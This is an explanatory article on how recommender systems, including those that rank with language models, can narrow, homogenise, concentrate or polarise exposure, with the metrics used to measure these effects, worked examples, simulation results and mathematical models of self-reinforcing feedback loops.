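# Polarised and self-reinforcing exposure in recommender systems that rank with language models

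## How recommenders choose what people see, and where language models enter

A recommender system is software that picks the few items a person will see from a collection too large to look through. It determines which video plays next, which products fill a shop's front page, and which posts appear in a feed and in what order. The items a person is shown are that person's exposure, whether or not they choose any of them. Most recommenders learn from records of what people clicked, watched or bought, and use them to predict what people will choose next. Earlier recommendations helped to produce those records, so the system learns partly from its own output. Researchers call this a feedback loop, and they were studying it long before chatbots. Since about 2023 they have also been building large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, into recommenders, so the loop can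 now include material that no user supplied.

### From catalogue to click and back

Suppose someone opens a video app. The catalogue holds millions of clips, too many for a model to examine closely before the screen loads, so a fast, rough method first cuts them to a few hundred candidates. A slower model ranks these, usually by estimating how likely this person is to click each clip or watch it to the end. A last step removes duplicates, inserts advertisements and shows perhaps ten clips. The person watches two and scrolls past the rest. The app logs what happened, and the company later retrains its models on the enlarged log. One round of recommending, recording choices and retraining is called a cycle.

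Conventional recommenders, which don't use a language model, rank items using patterns in how people interact with them. A common design gives every user and item a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until users are close to the items they have chosen. Two people with overlapping histories end up near each other, so a clip that one of them watched gets a high score for the other, and this requires no information about what the clip contains.

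*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020), a survey of more than 180 papers, divides the loop into three stages: users produce data, the data train a model, and the model serves users. Distortion can enter at each stage. People click only on what they see, so a missing click may mean that they disliked the item or that they never saw it (exposure bias). People also favour items at the top of a list, whether or not they are relevant (position bias). In most logs, a few items account for most of the activity, which leads models to recommend those items even more often than their popularity warrants (popularity bias).

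Retraining a recommender on recorded feedback creates a feedback loop. *DPR* (2023), a paper on correcting the bias that builds up through this loop, treats the new model as a maximum likelihood estimator, which means that training selects the parameters under which the recorded feedback is most probable. If the old model's choices shaped that feedback, the new model reflects those choices as well as the users' tastes.

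Suppose a viewer likes anime and travel clips equally and clicks on half of the clips shown of each kind. The app happens to show six anime clips and four travel clips, so the log records three anime clicks and two travel clicks. A model fitted only to the clicks will estimate that the viewer prefers anime three to two. If each later list divides its ten slots in that proportion, the six-to-four skew persists. If the app instead fills the next list with the highest-scoring clips, the list may be all anime, and travel clips then get no chance to earn clicks. Exposure is self-reinforcing when it makes more exposure of the same kind more likely in later cycles. The example suggests that the loop by itself may only preserve a skew, and that whether the skew grows depends largely on how the ranking step turns scores into slots.

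Dividing clicks by displays would correct the estimate for this viewer, who clicked on half of the displayed clips of each kind. Engineers attempt a similar correction at scale by weighting each recorded interaction by one over the probability that the log would contain it. They have to estimate that probability, though, and the estimates become unstable for items that the system rarely displayed. Displaying some items at random gives cleaner data, but Chen and colleagues point out that it harms users' experience and the company's profit.

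Many recommenders also have a faster feedback loop. Sequential recommenders take a user's most recent actions as input, so one click can change the next list before any retraining.

### Four patterns

Over many cycles the loop can change exposure in at least four ways, which much of the literature runs together.

- Narrowing happens to a single user, who sees fewer kinds of item over time. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, describe someone who watches several anime clips and, some rounds later, has a highly relevant feed from which travel and science are disappearing.
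- Homogenisation happens between users, who see increasingly similar items. Two friends with quite different tastes in music open the same app and find much the same playlist.
- Concentration concerns the items: a small share of them receives a large share of all exposure. An online bookshop may stock a million titles and give nearly all its recommendation slots to a few hundred bestsellers.
- Polarised exposure means that groups of users see increasingly different material. During a rail strike, one part of a town gets clips of the picket line and another part gets clips of stranded commuters.

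These can occur separately, and one can work against another. The anime viewer's feed and that of a neighbour who now sees only gardening have both narrowed, but they have become less alike. An app that shows everyone the same twenty clips on twenty subjects produces nearly complete homogenisation and concentration without narrowing anyone's range of subjects. Polarised exposure can occur alongside homogenisation within each group, which an average over all users can hide. In *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, a review of 144 articles, Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) note that concentration of consumption can accompany a loss of diversity across the whole system, but that diversity can also fall without any rise in concentration.

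A user who kept old recommendation lists could notice without help that they were narrowing. Homogenisation, concentration and polarised exposure appear only when somebody compares the lists of many users, so people call them ecosystem-level risks, meaning harms that are visible across all users, items and producers over time but not in one user's list. For example, a novelist whose book the system never displays loses readers, although no reader's page looks wrong. *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026), a study of recommenders built on language models, looks for problems at four levels: the ecosystem, which is the widest, then the feedback loop, the ranked list and the text that the language model writes.

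### Filter bubbles, echo chambers and cocoons

The popular names for these patterns are older than the distinctions, and they fit them loosely.

The term "filter bubble" comes from Eli Pariser's 2011 book. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) uses it only for the system's serving of a limited selection. Pappalardo and colleagues use it for content that conforms to a person's preferences or beliefs. In both senses it is closest to narrowing, but a filter bubble is a condition that a feed could be in from the first day, whereas narrowing is a change over time.

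"Echo chamber" is harder to match to one of the four patterns. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used it to describe people who mostly encounter political opinions like their own and become more convinced of them. Jiang and colleagues broaden it to any interest that repeated exposure strengthens or weakens in one person. Pappalardo and colleagues apply it to groups, defining it as an environment that reinforces its members' opinions or choices. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, emphasises that users deliberately seek out like-minded people. Polarised exposure is the closest of the four patterns, but each of these definitions also involves people's motives or reactions, which a record of exposure cannot show.

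Yang and colleagues use "information cocoon" to mean the whole self-reinforcing process. They look for it through narrowing, homogenisation and concentration, so the term covers these three patterns but not the splitting of users into groups.

When studies use "filter bubble" to mean different things, it is hard to tell whether their results conflict. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating the social effects of recommenders, defines filter bubbles as the result of showing people content similar to their history, and in the same sentence names isolation, polarisation and echo chambers as consequences. It also reports little consensus on long-term effects. Quantitative studies had found little evidence of filter bubbles, while ethnographic work suggested that they do occur. Differing definitions cannot explain all of this disagreement, because studies that used the same broad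 method also disagreed.

"Polarisation" causes the most confusion, with at least twelve definitions in use according to a count cited in a survey by Pappalardo and colleagues. Polarised exposure is about what the system shows people, while polarised opinion is about what they believe or how much they dislike the other side. Changing exposure does not necessarily change opinion. The survey summarises an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which 7,851 people used a purpose-built video site with clips about gun control and the minimum wage. Some got balanced recommendations and others got slanted ones. The slant changed which videos people picked and how much they engaged, but had no significant effect on their political attitudes.

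That is one experiment on two topics, and others have had more mixed results. Ludwig and colleagues assigned 750 people to different news recommenders and found no significant effect on polarisation in general, but longer use of a recommender that favoured negative articles did increase hostility between political camps. Evidence that groups see different content is therefore weak evidence that their views have moved apart. Differences in exposure can still matter in themselves, for instance when one group never sees a job advertisement or a public warning.

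Newer work on language models uses "polarisation" in yet another sense. Park and colleagues measure it partly by the distance between groups of users in a model's embeddings. That distance is a property of the model's internal numbers and only indirectly reflects what people see in their feeds.

### Where a language model can sit

A language model learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. It therefore brings associations that a conventional recommender starts without, such as which films are famous and what sort of person reads which sort of book. These associations are appealing for new users and new items, for which the log has little data. They are also a source of bias that doesn't come from the platform's own users, and once they affect what people see, the log records the resulting behaviour as ordinary behaviour.

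Park and colleagues surveyed how recommenders use language models in 116 studies from leading data mining and information retrieval conferences. Four of the studies date from 2023, 33 from 2024, 40 from 2025, and 39 from the first five months of 2026. They sorted the uses into five roles. Three dominate: supplying extra interactions, writing profiles or other representations of users and items, and making the recommendations, either by generating items or by reranking candidates. The other two are explaining recommendations in plain language and acting as an agent that runs the whole process. The survey covers only papers from these conferences, so its counts are weak evidence of how many working feeds use each design.

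**Simulated interactions.** A conventional recommender has no data to learn from when nobody has clicked an item. In one design that Park and colleagues describe, a language model receives a user's history and two such items picked at random, and selects the one the user would probably prefer. This choice is added to the training data as though the user had made it. The recommender then has some data on unclicked items, which could reduce the concentration of exposure on popular ones. But the training data now includes choices that no user made, and if the language model favours certain genres, the recommender will learn that bias as if it were users' taste.

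**Writing profiles.** The language model turns a user's history into a description, such as a list of liked and disliked genres, and the system converts the description into an embedding. From a list of films, the model may infer an age, gender or occupation for which the history offers little evidence. In tests by Park and colleagues, the model labelled many viewers "film critic", an occupation that did not exist in the dataset. Such a label can group together people whose behaviour has little in common. If they then receive similar lists and choose from them, their histories converge, and the next profile has better evidence for the original mistake. This route leads most directly to polarised exposure, because a stereotype sorts people into groups before their behaviour differs.

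A generative recommender writes its recommendations token by token instead of scoring a fixed list of items. In the simplest version, it receives a user's history and writes out titles. It can then recommend titles that do not exist, or favour works that are famous in its training text, regardless of how popular they are on the platform.

Other generative recommenders write codes. The system first assigns each item a short sequence of numbers, so an espresso machine might be 12-7-31, with 12 shared by all kitchen goods and 7 by everything to do with coffee. The model then generates the numbers in order, each depending on those before it. Yang and colleagues explain that this could either concentrate exposure or spread it. Because items share the beginnings of their codes, a drift towards one early number shifts exposure for a whole group of items, and narrowing at the first number limits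 everything after it. The same sharing could also spread exposure to obscure items whose codes are similar to those of popular ones. Codes derived from past behaviour can carry the popularity in that behaviour into the model's vocabulary. This type of recommender uses a method from language models but need not contain any knowledge drawn from text.

**Reranking.** A reranker reorders candidates that another system has already selected. It cannot restore an item that the earlier stage dropped. A language model used as a reranker works from the candidates' titles, descriptions and sometimes whole posts, which makes the ranking more sensitive to wording. Park and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues in which recommenders systematically favoured item descriptions written by language models over those written by people, which would reward sellers for writing like a language model. Park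 and colleagues also warn that a language model may order the same candidates differently on two identical runs. Small changes in order matter because people click what is at the top, and the log then records those clicks as preference.

Designers often combine these roles. The user profile a model writes for one prompt becomes part of the input to the next, so an invented occupation can influence the ranking of every candidate. It would be hard to trace the error to its source from the final list alone.

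Some companies use a different kind of ranker with a similar name. They take the transformer, the neural-network design underlying modern language models, and train it on sequences of engagement, such as a user liking one post, skipping the next and replying to a third. The model learns to predict the user's next action, much as a language model predicts the next word. X, formerly Twitter, has published code for a ranker of this kind. A model trained only on such sequences has learned nothing from text that would help it guess that somebody is a film critic, and a post's wording cannot affect its score unless engineers add the text as an input. As in a conventional recommender, bias enters through the log, but here it enters in two ways, because past exposure shapes both the training data and the history the model receives each time it ranks.

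## Measuring accuracy, concentration and separation

Engineers usually choose between rankers by how well each one predicts users' past choices. These accuracy scores show very little about narrowing, homogenisation, concentration or polarised exposure. Researchers measure those effects from the lists a system displays, and rankers with identical accuracy can get opposite results on these measures.

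### Recall and NDCG

To test a ranker without showing its results to users, a researcher takes a log of past behaviour and sets part of it aside as held-out data, often each user's latest choices. The ranker trains on the rest and produces a list for each user, and the researcher checks whether the held-out choices are on it. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, describes this as the dominant method in recommender research. It is inexpensive and repeatable, and it doesn't require a live platform, which few academics have access to.

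Recall is the share of a user's held-out choices that appear in the top K places of the list, averaged over users:

Recall@K = (held-out items in the top K) / (all held-out items)

Recall ignores the order within those K places. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG, gives more credit to items nearer the top. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *Hidden Disparities in Ranking*, give the usual form. Let yⱼ be 1 if the item in position j is one of the user's held-out choices, and 0 if it isn't:

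DCG@K = Σ yⱼ / log₂(1 + j), summed over positions 1 to K

NDCG@K = DCG@K / (DCG@K of the best possible ordering)

For a user with one held-out item, NDCG is 1 if the item comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, 0.5 if it comes third and 0 if it is missing.

Exposure bias affects both scores. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026) points out that the scores count an item as a mistake if the user has no recorded interaction with it. A ranker gets no credit for finding a book that the user would have loved but the old system never displayed.

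Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, checked how well offline tests reflect what people like. They ranked the same models once with the usual test on sparse logs and once against datasets with dense user feedback, then correlated the two rankings. Agreement varied with the dataset and with the measure they chose for the dense data, and no sparse test design was best in every case.

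### Why the test leaves out feedback

The log in such a test is complete before the test begins, so it reflects only the exposure that the old system produced. Nobody sees the new ranker's lists, so they affect neither clicks nor the training of later models. A ranker that would remove travel clips from a feed over ten cycles can therefore get the same score as one that would keep them. A larger or cleaner log would not help, because it would still lack the choices people would make after seeing the new ranker's lists.

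Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, compared accuracy scores with long-run effects. They simulated 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each of four US metropolitan areas, using daily schedules from GPS records. A recommender suggested nearby venues each time a resident went out to eat, and it retrained weekly for about three simulated years.

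The team scored four algorithms on NDCG in the usual way, by how well they predicted real visits, and then measured two outcomes inside the simulation. Income segregation is 0 when a person's time at venues is spread evenly over people from four income groups, and 1 when the person meets only one group. The other outcome is the share of venues that simulated residents stopped visiting. These are the results for Boston:

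| What the algorithm recommends | NDCG@20 | Income segregation | Venues left unvisited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places this person visits most | 0.322 | 0.353 | 45.8% |
| Places similar to those visited | 0.308 | 0.283 | 21.0% |
| Places that similar people visit | 0.271 | 0.225 | 61.8% |
| Places where people in general go next | 0.066 | 0.182 | 47.1% |

In all four areas, the more accurate the algorithm, the more segregated the residents became. The most accurate one left them 15 to 21% more segregated than in their recorded movements, for which the segregation score in Boston was 0.291. People tend to return to familiar places, so an algorithm that recommends them predicts past visits well. Residents who follow it keep meeting the same sort of people.

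The study tested only four algorithms, and in the main runs residents followed the recommendations on every trip, although the order of the algorithms in Boston was the same when residents followed them less often. The values in the table's last column also don't rise or fall consistently with accuracy. The study is good evidence that an accuracy test can select the ranker with the worst effect on segregation, but weak evidence that accurate rankers usually have worse effects.

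### Five measures of exposure

The measures below use only the lists that a system displays. Yang and colleagues compute the first four at every cycle of their simulation.

**Category entropy** measures how broad one user's list is, so a fall over time indicates narrowing. If p(c) is the share of the list that belongs to category c, then

Entropy = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

A list from a single category has entropy 0. An even split between two categories gives 1 bit, and an even split among four gives 2 bits. Researchers usually report the average over users.

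**Average pairwise Jaccard overlap** measures homogenisation. For two users with lists L(u) and L(v), it is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one:

Overlap = |L(u) ∩ L(v)| / |L(u) ∪ L(v)|

The average over all pairs of users is 0 when no two users share an item and 1 when all users have the same list.

**Catalogue coverage** is the share of all items that reach anybody:

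Coverage = (items on at least one list) / (items in the catalogue)

Coverage gives an item that appears on one list the same weight as an item that appears on a million, so it can stay high while a few items get nearly all the exposure.

**The Gini coefficient** measures that inequality. Let sᵢ be the number of lists that include item i, n the number of items and m the average of the sᵢ:

Gini = Σᵢ Σⱼ |sᵢ − sⱼ| / (2n²m)

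The Gini coefficient is 0 when every item gets equal exposure and close to 1 when a few items get almost all of it. The result depends heavily on whether n, the number of items, includes those that nobody saw. If a shop with a thousand products displays only ten of them, all equally often, the coefficient is 0.99 over the whole catalogue and 0 over the ten. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026), a study of how training can concentrate a language model's recommendations, includes the unseen items. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) also applies the coefficient to individuals, counting only the items each person has consumed, so a listener who plays two artists equally often gets the same score of 0 as one who plays two hundred equally often.

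**The group gap** measures polarised exposure. For groups g and h, let q(c) be the average share of category c in the group's lists:

Gap = ½ Σ |q_g(c) − q_h(c)|, summed over categories

The measure is 0 when both groups get the same mix of categories and 1 when they have no category in common. Taturyan and colleagues report that Kheya and colleagues compare the category shares of men's and women's lists and penalise the difference during training.

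### Three rankers with the same recall

Suppose a catalogue has eight items, with items 1 to 4 in category A and items 5 to 8 in category B. Three rankers, P, H and M, each show two items to each of four users, whose later choices are recorded in the held-out log.

| User | Later choice | P shows | H shows | M shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1 | 1 | 1, 2 | 1, 5 | 1, 6 |
| u2 | 6 | 3, 4 | 1, 5 | 3, 8 |
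| u3 | 5 | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 5, 2 |
| u4 | 2 | 7, 8 | 1, 5 | 7, 4 |

Every ranker includes the choices of u1 and u3 and misses those of u2 and u4, so all three have a recall of 0.5. If the order within each list counts, P and M also tie on NDCG at 0.5, while H gets 0.41 because u3's choice comes second. The exposure measures come out as follows:

| Measure | P | H | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category entropy | 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
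| Pairwise overlap | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Gap between u1–u2 and u3–u4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

H's Gini coefficient is 0.75, the highest value possible when every list holds two different items out of eight. Items 1 and 5 are on four lists each and the other six are on none, so the average is 1. Twelve pairs combine a displayed item with an undisplayed one, and each has a difference of 4. Each pair appears twice in the formula, so the differences add up to 96, and dividing by 2 × 64 × 1 gives 0.75.

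P and M both get the best possible results on coverage, Gini and overlap. But P shows u1 and u2 only items from category A, and u3 and u4 only items from category B. Coverage and the Gini coefficient are calculated from totals over all users, so they don't record who saw what. Overlap doesn't take category into account, so u1 differs as much from u2 as from u3 on that measure. The main measure in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, the number of different items in first place, is also four for both P and M. A platform that monitored only concentration would not detect P's split.

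The split does not follow the users' tastes either. In each pair, one person later chose from category A and the other from category B.

Entropy distinguishes P from M, but it would also be 0 if P showed category A to everyone, even though the groups would not be split. With more categories, groups can separate while entropy stays high. If one group gets half sport and half crime, and another gets half health and half science, every list has an entropy of 1 bit and the gap between the groups is 1.

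The group gap also has weaknesses. It is 0 for H, even though H hides three quarters of the catalogue. It also depends on comparing the right groups. Under P, the gap is 0 if u1 and u3 form one group and u2 and u4 form the other. Differences between groups can also cancel out. Taturyan and colleagues, who measure how much exposure goes to items that users want, describe a job site that serves men and women equally well overall but favours one group for administrative posts and the other for managerial ones.

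Similar disagreements occur in full-sized simulations. On a dataset of toys and games, Yang and colleagues found that the generative recommender TIGER ended with the lowest overlap of the four models they compared (0.014) and the highest Gini coefficient (0.970). The two results are compatible because the catalogue is large. If 358 of its 11,924 items shared all the exposure equally, the Gini coefficient would be 0.97, but two random lists of five drawn from those 358 would have an item in common only about 7% of the time. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) reports a related pattern in online retail, where individuals bought a wider range of products while total demand became concentrated on fewer products.

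One response is to split a single score into parts, as *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) does with an inequality index that separates differences between groups of sellers from differences within each group. The index can be made more or less sensitive to different parts of the distribution, and this choice can change which recommender looks fairer. It is more informative than one Gini value, but it measures inequality among the people who supply items. Ranker P treats every item equally, so such an index would show no inequality.

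### What a measure needs before it shows self-reinforcement

The gap of 1 under P applies to a single moment. Suppose each user now clicks one of the two displayed items at random. The new log contains only A clicks from u1 and u2 and only B clicks from u3 and u4, although both pairs started with mixed tastes. If a model trained on this log separates the two pairs again, the data will give good statistical support for that separation.

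If a researcher then uses the new clicks as held-out data, a ranker that repeats P's lists gets a recall of 1. The expected recall is 0.5 for M and 0.25 for H. All three tied on the earlier log, but P now scores highest because its lists determined what people could click.

To find such an effect in a real system, researchers first need to take the same measurement at every cycle, because comparing only end points can mislead. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated purchases on Amazon and listening on Last.fm with eight recommenders, retrained monthly over two years, and varied how often users followed the recommendations. Within each Last.fm run, individual users' consumption became less varied month after month. Users who followed recommendations more often still had more varied consumption at the end, because following them more often mostly raised the starting level. Comparing only the end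 points would therefore suggest that recommenders broaden tastes.

A trend alone does not establish its cause. In the same study, the decline appeared at every rate of following recommendations, including zero, so something other than following recommendations must account for at least part of it. One candidate is the study's rule for unaided choices, which draws 40% of its options from what a person has already consumed most and so could build habits without any recommender. In live data, a measure can also drift because of the season, the news or additions to the catalogue.

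Researchers therefore need a comparison run in which the loop is broken. Weng and colleagues ran each algorithm a second time, trained once at the start and never again, with everything else unchanged. They then calculated how much of the loss of venues came from retraining:

Share due to retraining = (unvisited with retraining − unvisited without) / (unvisited with retraining)

Across the four areas, 21 to 71% of venues ended up without visits when the algorithm retrained, compared with 5 to 30% when it did not. Retraining accounted for 55 to 75% of the loss under every algorithm. For segregation, the effect of retraining divided by the total departure from residents' recorded movements was 74 to 79% for the most accurate algorithm.

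A run with another ranker is also useful, because the effect of retraining under one ranker may not hold under others. In the same simulation, retraining raised segregation under the algorithm that recommends a person's usual places and lowered it under two of the others.

Stopping retraining does not always remove all the feedback, because a frozen sequential recommender still responds to clicks on its own lists. Comparing it with a retrained recommender then captures only the slower feedback through retraining, and could underestimate the total feedback.

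*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* uses a simpler test. It compares a model before and after a round of training, and defines "exposure collapse" as a fall of at least 30% in the number of different items ranked first. The threshold is a working convention. A fall of that size shows that the training concentrated exposure, but not whether users' responses would concentrate it further.

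A small sample can also create apparent narrowing. Woojin Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, audited six months of logs from a news app and compared the categories in users' recommendation lists with the categories they clicked. Entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, was on average 0.288 lower for clicks. But people had far more recommendations than clicks, and a handful of articles can cover only a few categories. When Park randomly sampled as many recommendations as clicks for each person, the difference shrank to 0.032 among people with at least five clicks and to about 0.01 among those with at least ten. After the same correction, the sum of squared category shares still showed somewhat more concentrated clicking. Comparisons of entropy between groups or between months therefore need lists of equal length.

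### Choosing a baseline

A trajectory shows how a feed changes, but judging whether the feed is skewed requires a standard of comparison. Suppose someone follows ten accounts, one of which posts 90 times a day while the other nine post ten times each. The busy account received 30% of this person's past clicks, and the ranker now gives it 30% of the feed.

*Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* (2018) uses past behaviour as its baseline, comparing how strongly a group's recommendations favour a category with how strongly the group's recorded choices did. The drawback is that a system that preserves a skew from earlier recommendations appears to have no skew.

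The busy account would fill half of a chronological feed, so the ranker has demoted it relative to that baseline. Chronological order rewards volume, although people often regard it as neutral because no algorithm selects the posts. It gives each followed account exposure in proportion to how much it posts, as the model in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) makes explicit.

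Under equal exposure, each of the ten accounts would get a tenth, so the ranker has tripled the busy account's share relative to that baseline. The Gini coefficient always uses this baseline. Equal shares are a reasonable standard for rival sellers of similar goods, but a strange one for a library that holds both a current bestseller and a 1987 tax manual.

*Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (2026) finds that researchers use the term "popularity bias" for three different concepts: how popular the recommended items are, how unequal exposure is across items, and how far the popularity of the recommendations differs from that of the user's past choices. One published metric for this difference gives the same score whether a user is steered towards hits or towards obscure items.

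### Category labels

Entropy and the group gap also depend on how items are categorised. In the example above, let A and B be subjects, and suppose that odd-numbered items come from left-wing authors and even-numbered items from right-wing ones. If we categorise items by their authors' politics instead of by subject, each of P's lists is evenly balanced and the gap between the pairs disappears. H, which looked balanced by subject, shows everybody only left-wing authors.

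The result also depends on how fine the categories are. For one generative recommender, Yang and colleagues found that entropy ended below its starting value with broad toy categories but stayed above it with finer ones. In news, categories such as sport and business are easy to obtain but carry little information about viewpoint, so Park makes no claim about ideological polarisation.

Labelling viewpoint or extremity requires judgement. Ghasemian, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems*, had two people judge whether each of 300 videos was conspiratorial or extreme. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.44, where 1 is perfect. A language model labelling the same videos found 88% of those whose final human label was problematic, but 38% of the videos it flagged were false alarms. Such errors tend to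 blur a real difference between groups if they are equally common in all of them, but can create a false difference if the model flags one political side more readily.

### When a high value is a harm

Researchers studying news recommenders have tried to connect the measures to the purpose of exposure. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, meaning variety of any kind, from normative diversity, meaning variety that serves a social purpose such as including minority opinions. Much of this work builds on *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020), which proposes five metrics tied to theories of democracy: calibration, fragmentation, activation, representation and alternative voices.

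Later papers turned these into distances between distributions. In *D-RDW* (2025), calibration compares a user's list with that user's history, representation compares the political parties in the list with those in the pool of available articles, and fragmentation compares users with one another. *Improving and Evaluating the Detection of Fragmentation in News Recommendations* (2023) defines fragmentation as 1 minus an overlap score that gives more weight to the top of the list, averaged over all pairs of users. If it counted single items, P and M would both get the maximum of 1. The paper instead groups articles about the same event, so two people who read different reports of one strike count as having seen the same story.

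Vrijenhoek and colleagues argue that the desirable value depends on the theory of democracy a news organisation adopts. On a liberal view, readers know best what they need, so a football fan and a gardener may get entirely separate news. On a participatory view, citizens need common topics, though not necessarily the same articles, which is roughly what M provides. A deliberative view asks for a plurality of opinions on the issues under public debate, and a critical view asks for more prominence for marginalised groups. A publisher with a liberal view could therefore accept high fragmentation that one with a participatory view would consider a failure. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that scores in RADio, a framework that puts these metrics on a scale from 0 to 1, are not good or bad in themselves.

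*Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice explicit in software. An editor sets a target distribution, such as 50 mentions each for two parties, and the system selects articles to match. Whether parties of very different size should get equal mentions remains open, but readers and regulators can at least see the target and argue with it.

A feed's average political position does not show how widely its posts vary. A feed split evenly between far-left and far-right posts has the same average position as a feed of centrist posts. *Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks* (2026) therefore describes an index that combines the distance between a user's beliefs and the feed's average position with the spread of positions in the feed. The index requires knowing the user's beliefs, which exposure logs do not contain.

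Even a well-measured separation can be harmless. Ghasemian and colleagues write that recommending videos that match a viewer's politics is "not inherently problematic", though a strong match can narrow the range of views on offer. *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity* (2026) measures how far a news recommender's output concentrates on a few articles, but does not claim that this causes filter bubbles or political polarisation. *Bias Disparity in Recommendation Systems* gives the example of a gap between what men and women see, which is expected in a clothes shop but undesirable in job advertisements.

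## Mathematical models of self-reinforcing exposure

Whether a skew in exposure grows, persists or fades depends on how strongly each cycle favours whatever is already ahead. As an illustration, suppose a feed has two categories, and let x be the first category's share of exposure. Its share in the next cycle is

x′ = xᵇ / (xᵇ + (1 − x)ᵇ)

The exponent b is the strength with which the system favours what already leads. From a 60% share, three values of b give these results:

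| b | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Each cycle raises the odds, x/(1 − x), to the power b. With b = 2, odds of 1.5 to 1 become 2.25, then about 5, then about 26. With b = 1, the odds stay the same, as they did for the anime viewer whose slots were divided in proportion to past clicks. With b below 1, the odds move towards even.

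When b is above 1, an even split is unstable. If b is 2 and two groups start with shares of 51% and 49%, after seven cycles the first group's share is above 99% and the second's is below 1%, so polarised exposure can grow from a tiny difference. If both groups start at 51%, the same rule homogenises their exposure by giving them the same feed.

In a real system, b would combine the ranker's behaviour with users' reactions. Published models treat the two separately, and most also let exposure change what users like.

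### Interest that runs to extremes

Jiang and colleagues model one user's interests as a dynamical system, a set of quantities whose next values depend on the current ones. The user's interest in item a at step t is a number μₜ(a), which is high if they like the item and negative if they dislike it. At each step, the user's clicks can change both their interests and the system's predictions.

The total change since the start is

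‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √ Σ (μₜ(a) − μ₀(a))², summed over items

Interest is weakly degenerate if this distance is certain to exceed any given bound at some time, even if it repeatedly falls back. It is strongly degenerate if the distance tends to infinity, so that it eventually stays above any given bound.

Two theorems give sufficient conditions for weak and strong degeneracy of interest in an item that the system never stops displaying. Apart from a technical continuity requirement, weak degeneracy follows if there is a threshold such that each display has some chance of raising interest that is at or above it, and some chance of lowering interest that is at or below it. Strong degeneracy follows if, in addition, each change in interest is no larger than some maximum, and each display on average raises very high interest by at least a fixed amount and lowers very low interest by at least a fixed amount.

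Meeting the first condition is weak evidence of reinforcement, because a random walk eventually passes any limit. A user whose interest rises or falls by 0.01 with each coin toss would meet the condition. Only the second condition describes a user whose interest grows because it is already high.

A simpler version without chance shows how much depends on the user:

μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + c

If k is positive, interest grows exponentially, unless it starts exactly at the balance point −c/k. If k is between −2 and 0, interest settles at that point no matter how often the system displays the item. With c = 0 and a starting interest of 1, ten displays raise interest to 2.6 when k is 0.1 and lower it to 0.35 when k is −0.1.

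### Why an accurate model can degenerate fastest

An accurate model displays what the user likes most at the moment. The user probably clicks, which strengthens the interest and keeps the item at the top. A less accurate model fills some slots with items that get few clicks. Jiang and colleagues consider the extreme case of an "oracle", whose estimates of the user's interests are exact, and argue that always displaying its top items leads to the fastest degeneration.

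The argument depends on the surfacing assumption, that the items in which interest grows fastest eventually reach the top of the list. The assumption can fail. Suppose a viewer's interest in anime is 2 and grows by 0.001 per click, while interest in chess is 1 and would grow by 0.01 per click. An oracle with one slot shows only anime, so interest in chess never grows. Showing chess at random often enough would start that growth.

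The team's simulations, which used 100 items, five slots and 5,000 steps, show both effects. Each click moved interest in an item by a fixed amount, and a missed click moved it the other way. The oracle changed interests faster than two standard algorithms that balance trying items with repeating successful ones, and random choice changed them most slowly. Every method except random choice soon gave most exposure to about five items. Adding small random errors to the oracle's scores sped up the change in interests, while larger errors slowed it.

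About half the items in these simulations had a negative step, so a click on one reduced interest in it. Interest in such items tends back towards zero, so the theorem on strong degeneracy does not cover them, although Jiang and colleagues apply it to every item.

Continuous random exploration slows degeneration by spreading exposure over more items. If a recommender shows five of 100 items at each step, five favourites could appear every time, whereas random choice shows each item about once in twenty steps. Exploration doesn't stop degeneration if the user's interest in whatever is shown reinforces itself.

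To stop interests from degenerating, the system has to limit how often any one item appears. The number of slots to fill grows in proportion to time. If the catalogue grows more slowly, the average number of displays per item rises without limit, so no fixed cap can hold. A cap is possible if the catalogue grows at least linearly, but the ranker must also show the new items. The oracle kept displaying old favourites, and interests degenerated at every growth rate the team tried.

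Random choice seemed to halt degeneration even when the catalogue grew only with the square root of time. But after 10,000 steps, that catalogue had about 600 items for 50,000 slots, an average of about 83 displays per item. Each display moved interest by at most 0.01, so a longer run might give a different result.

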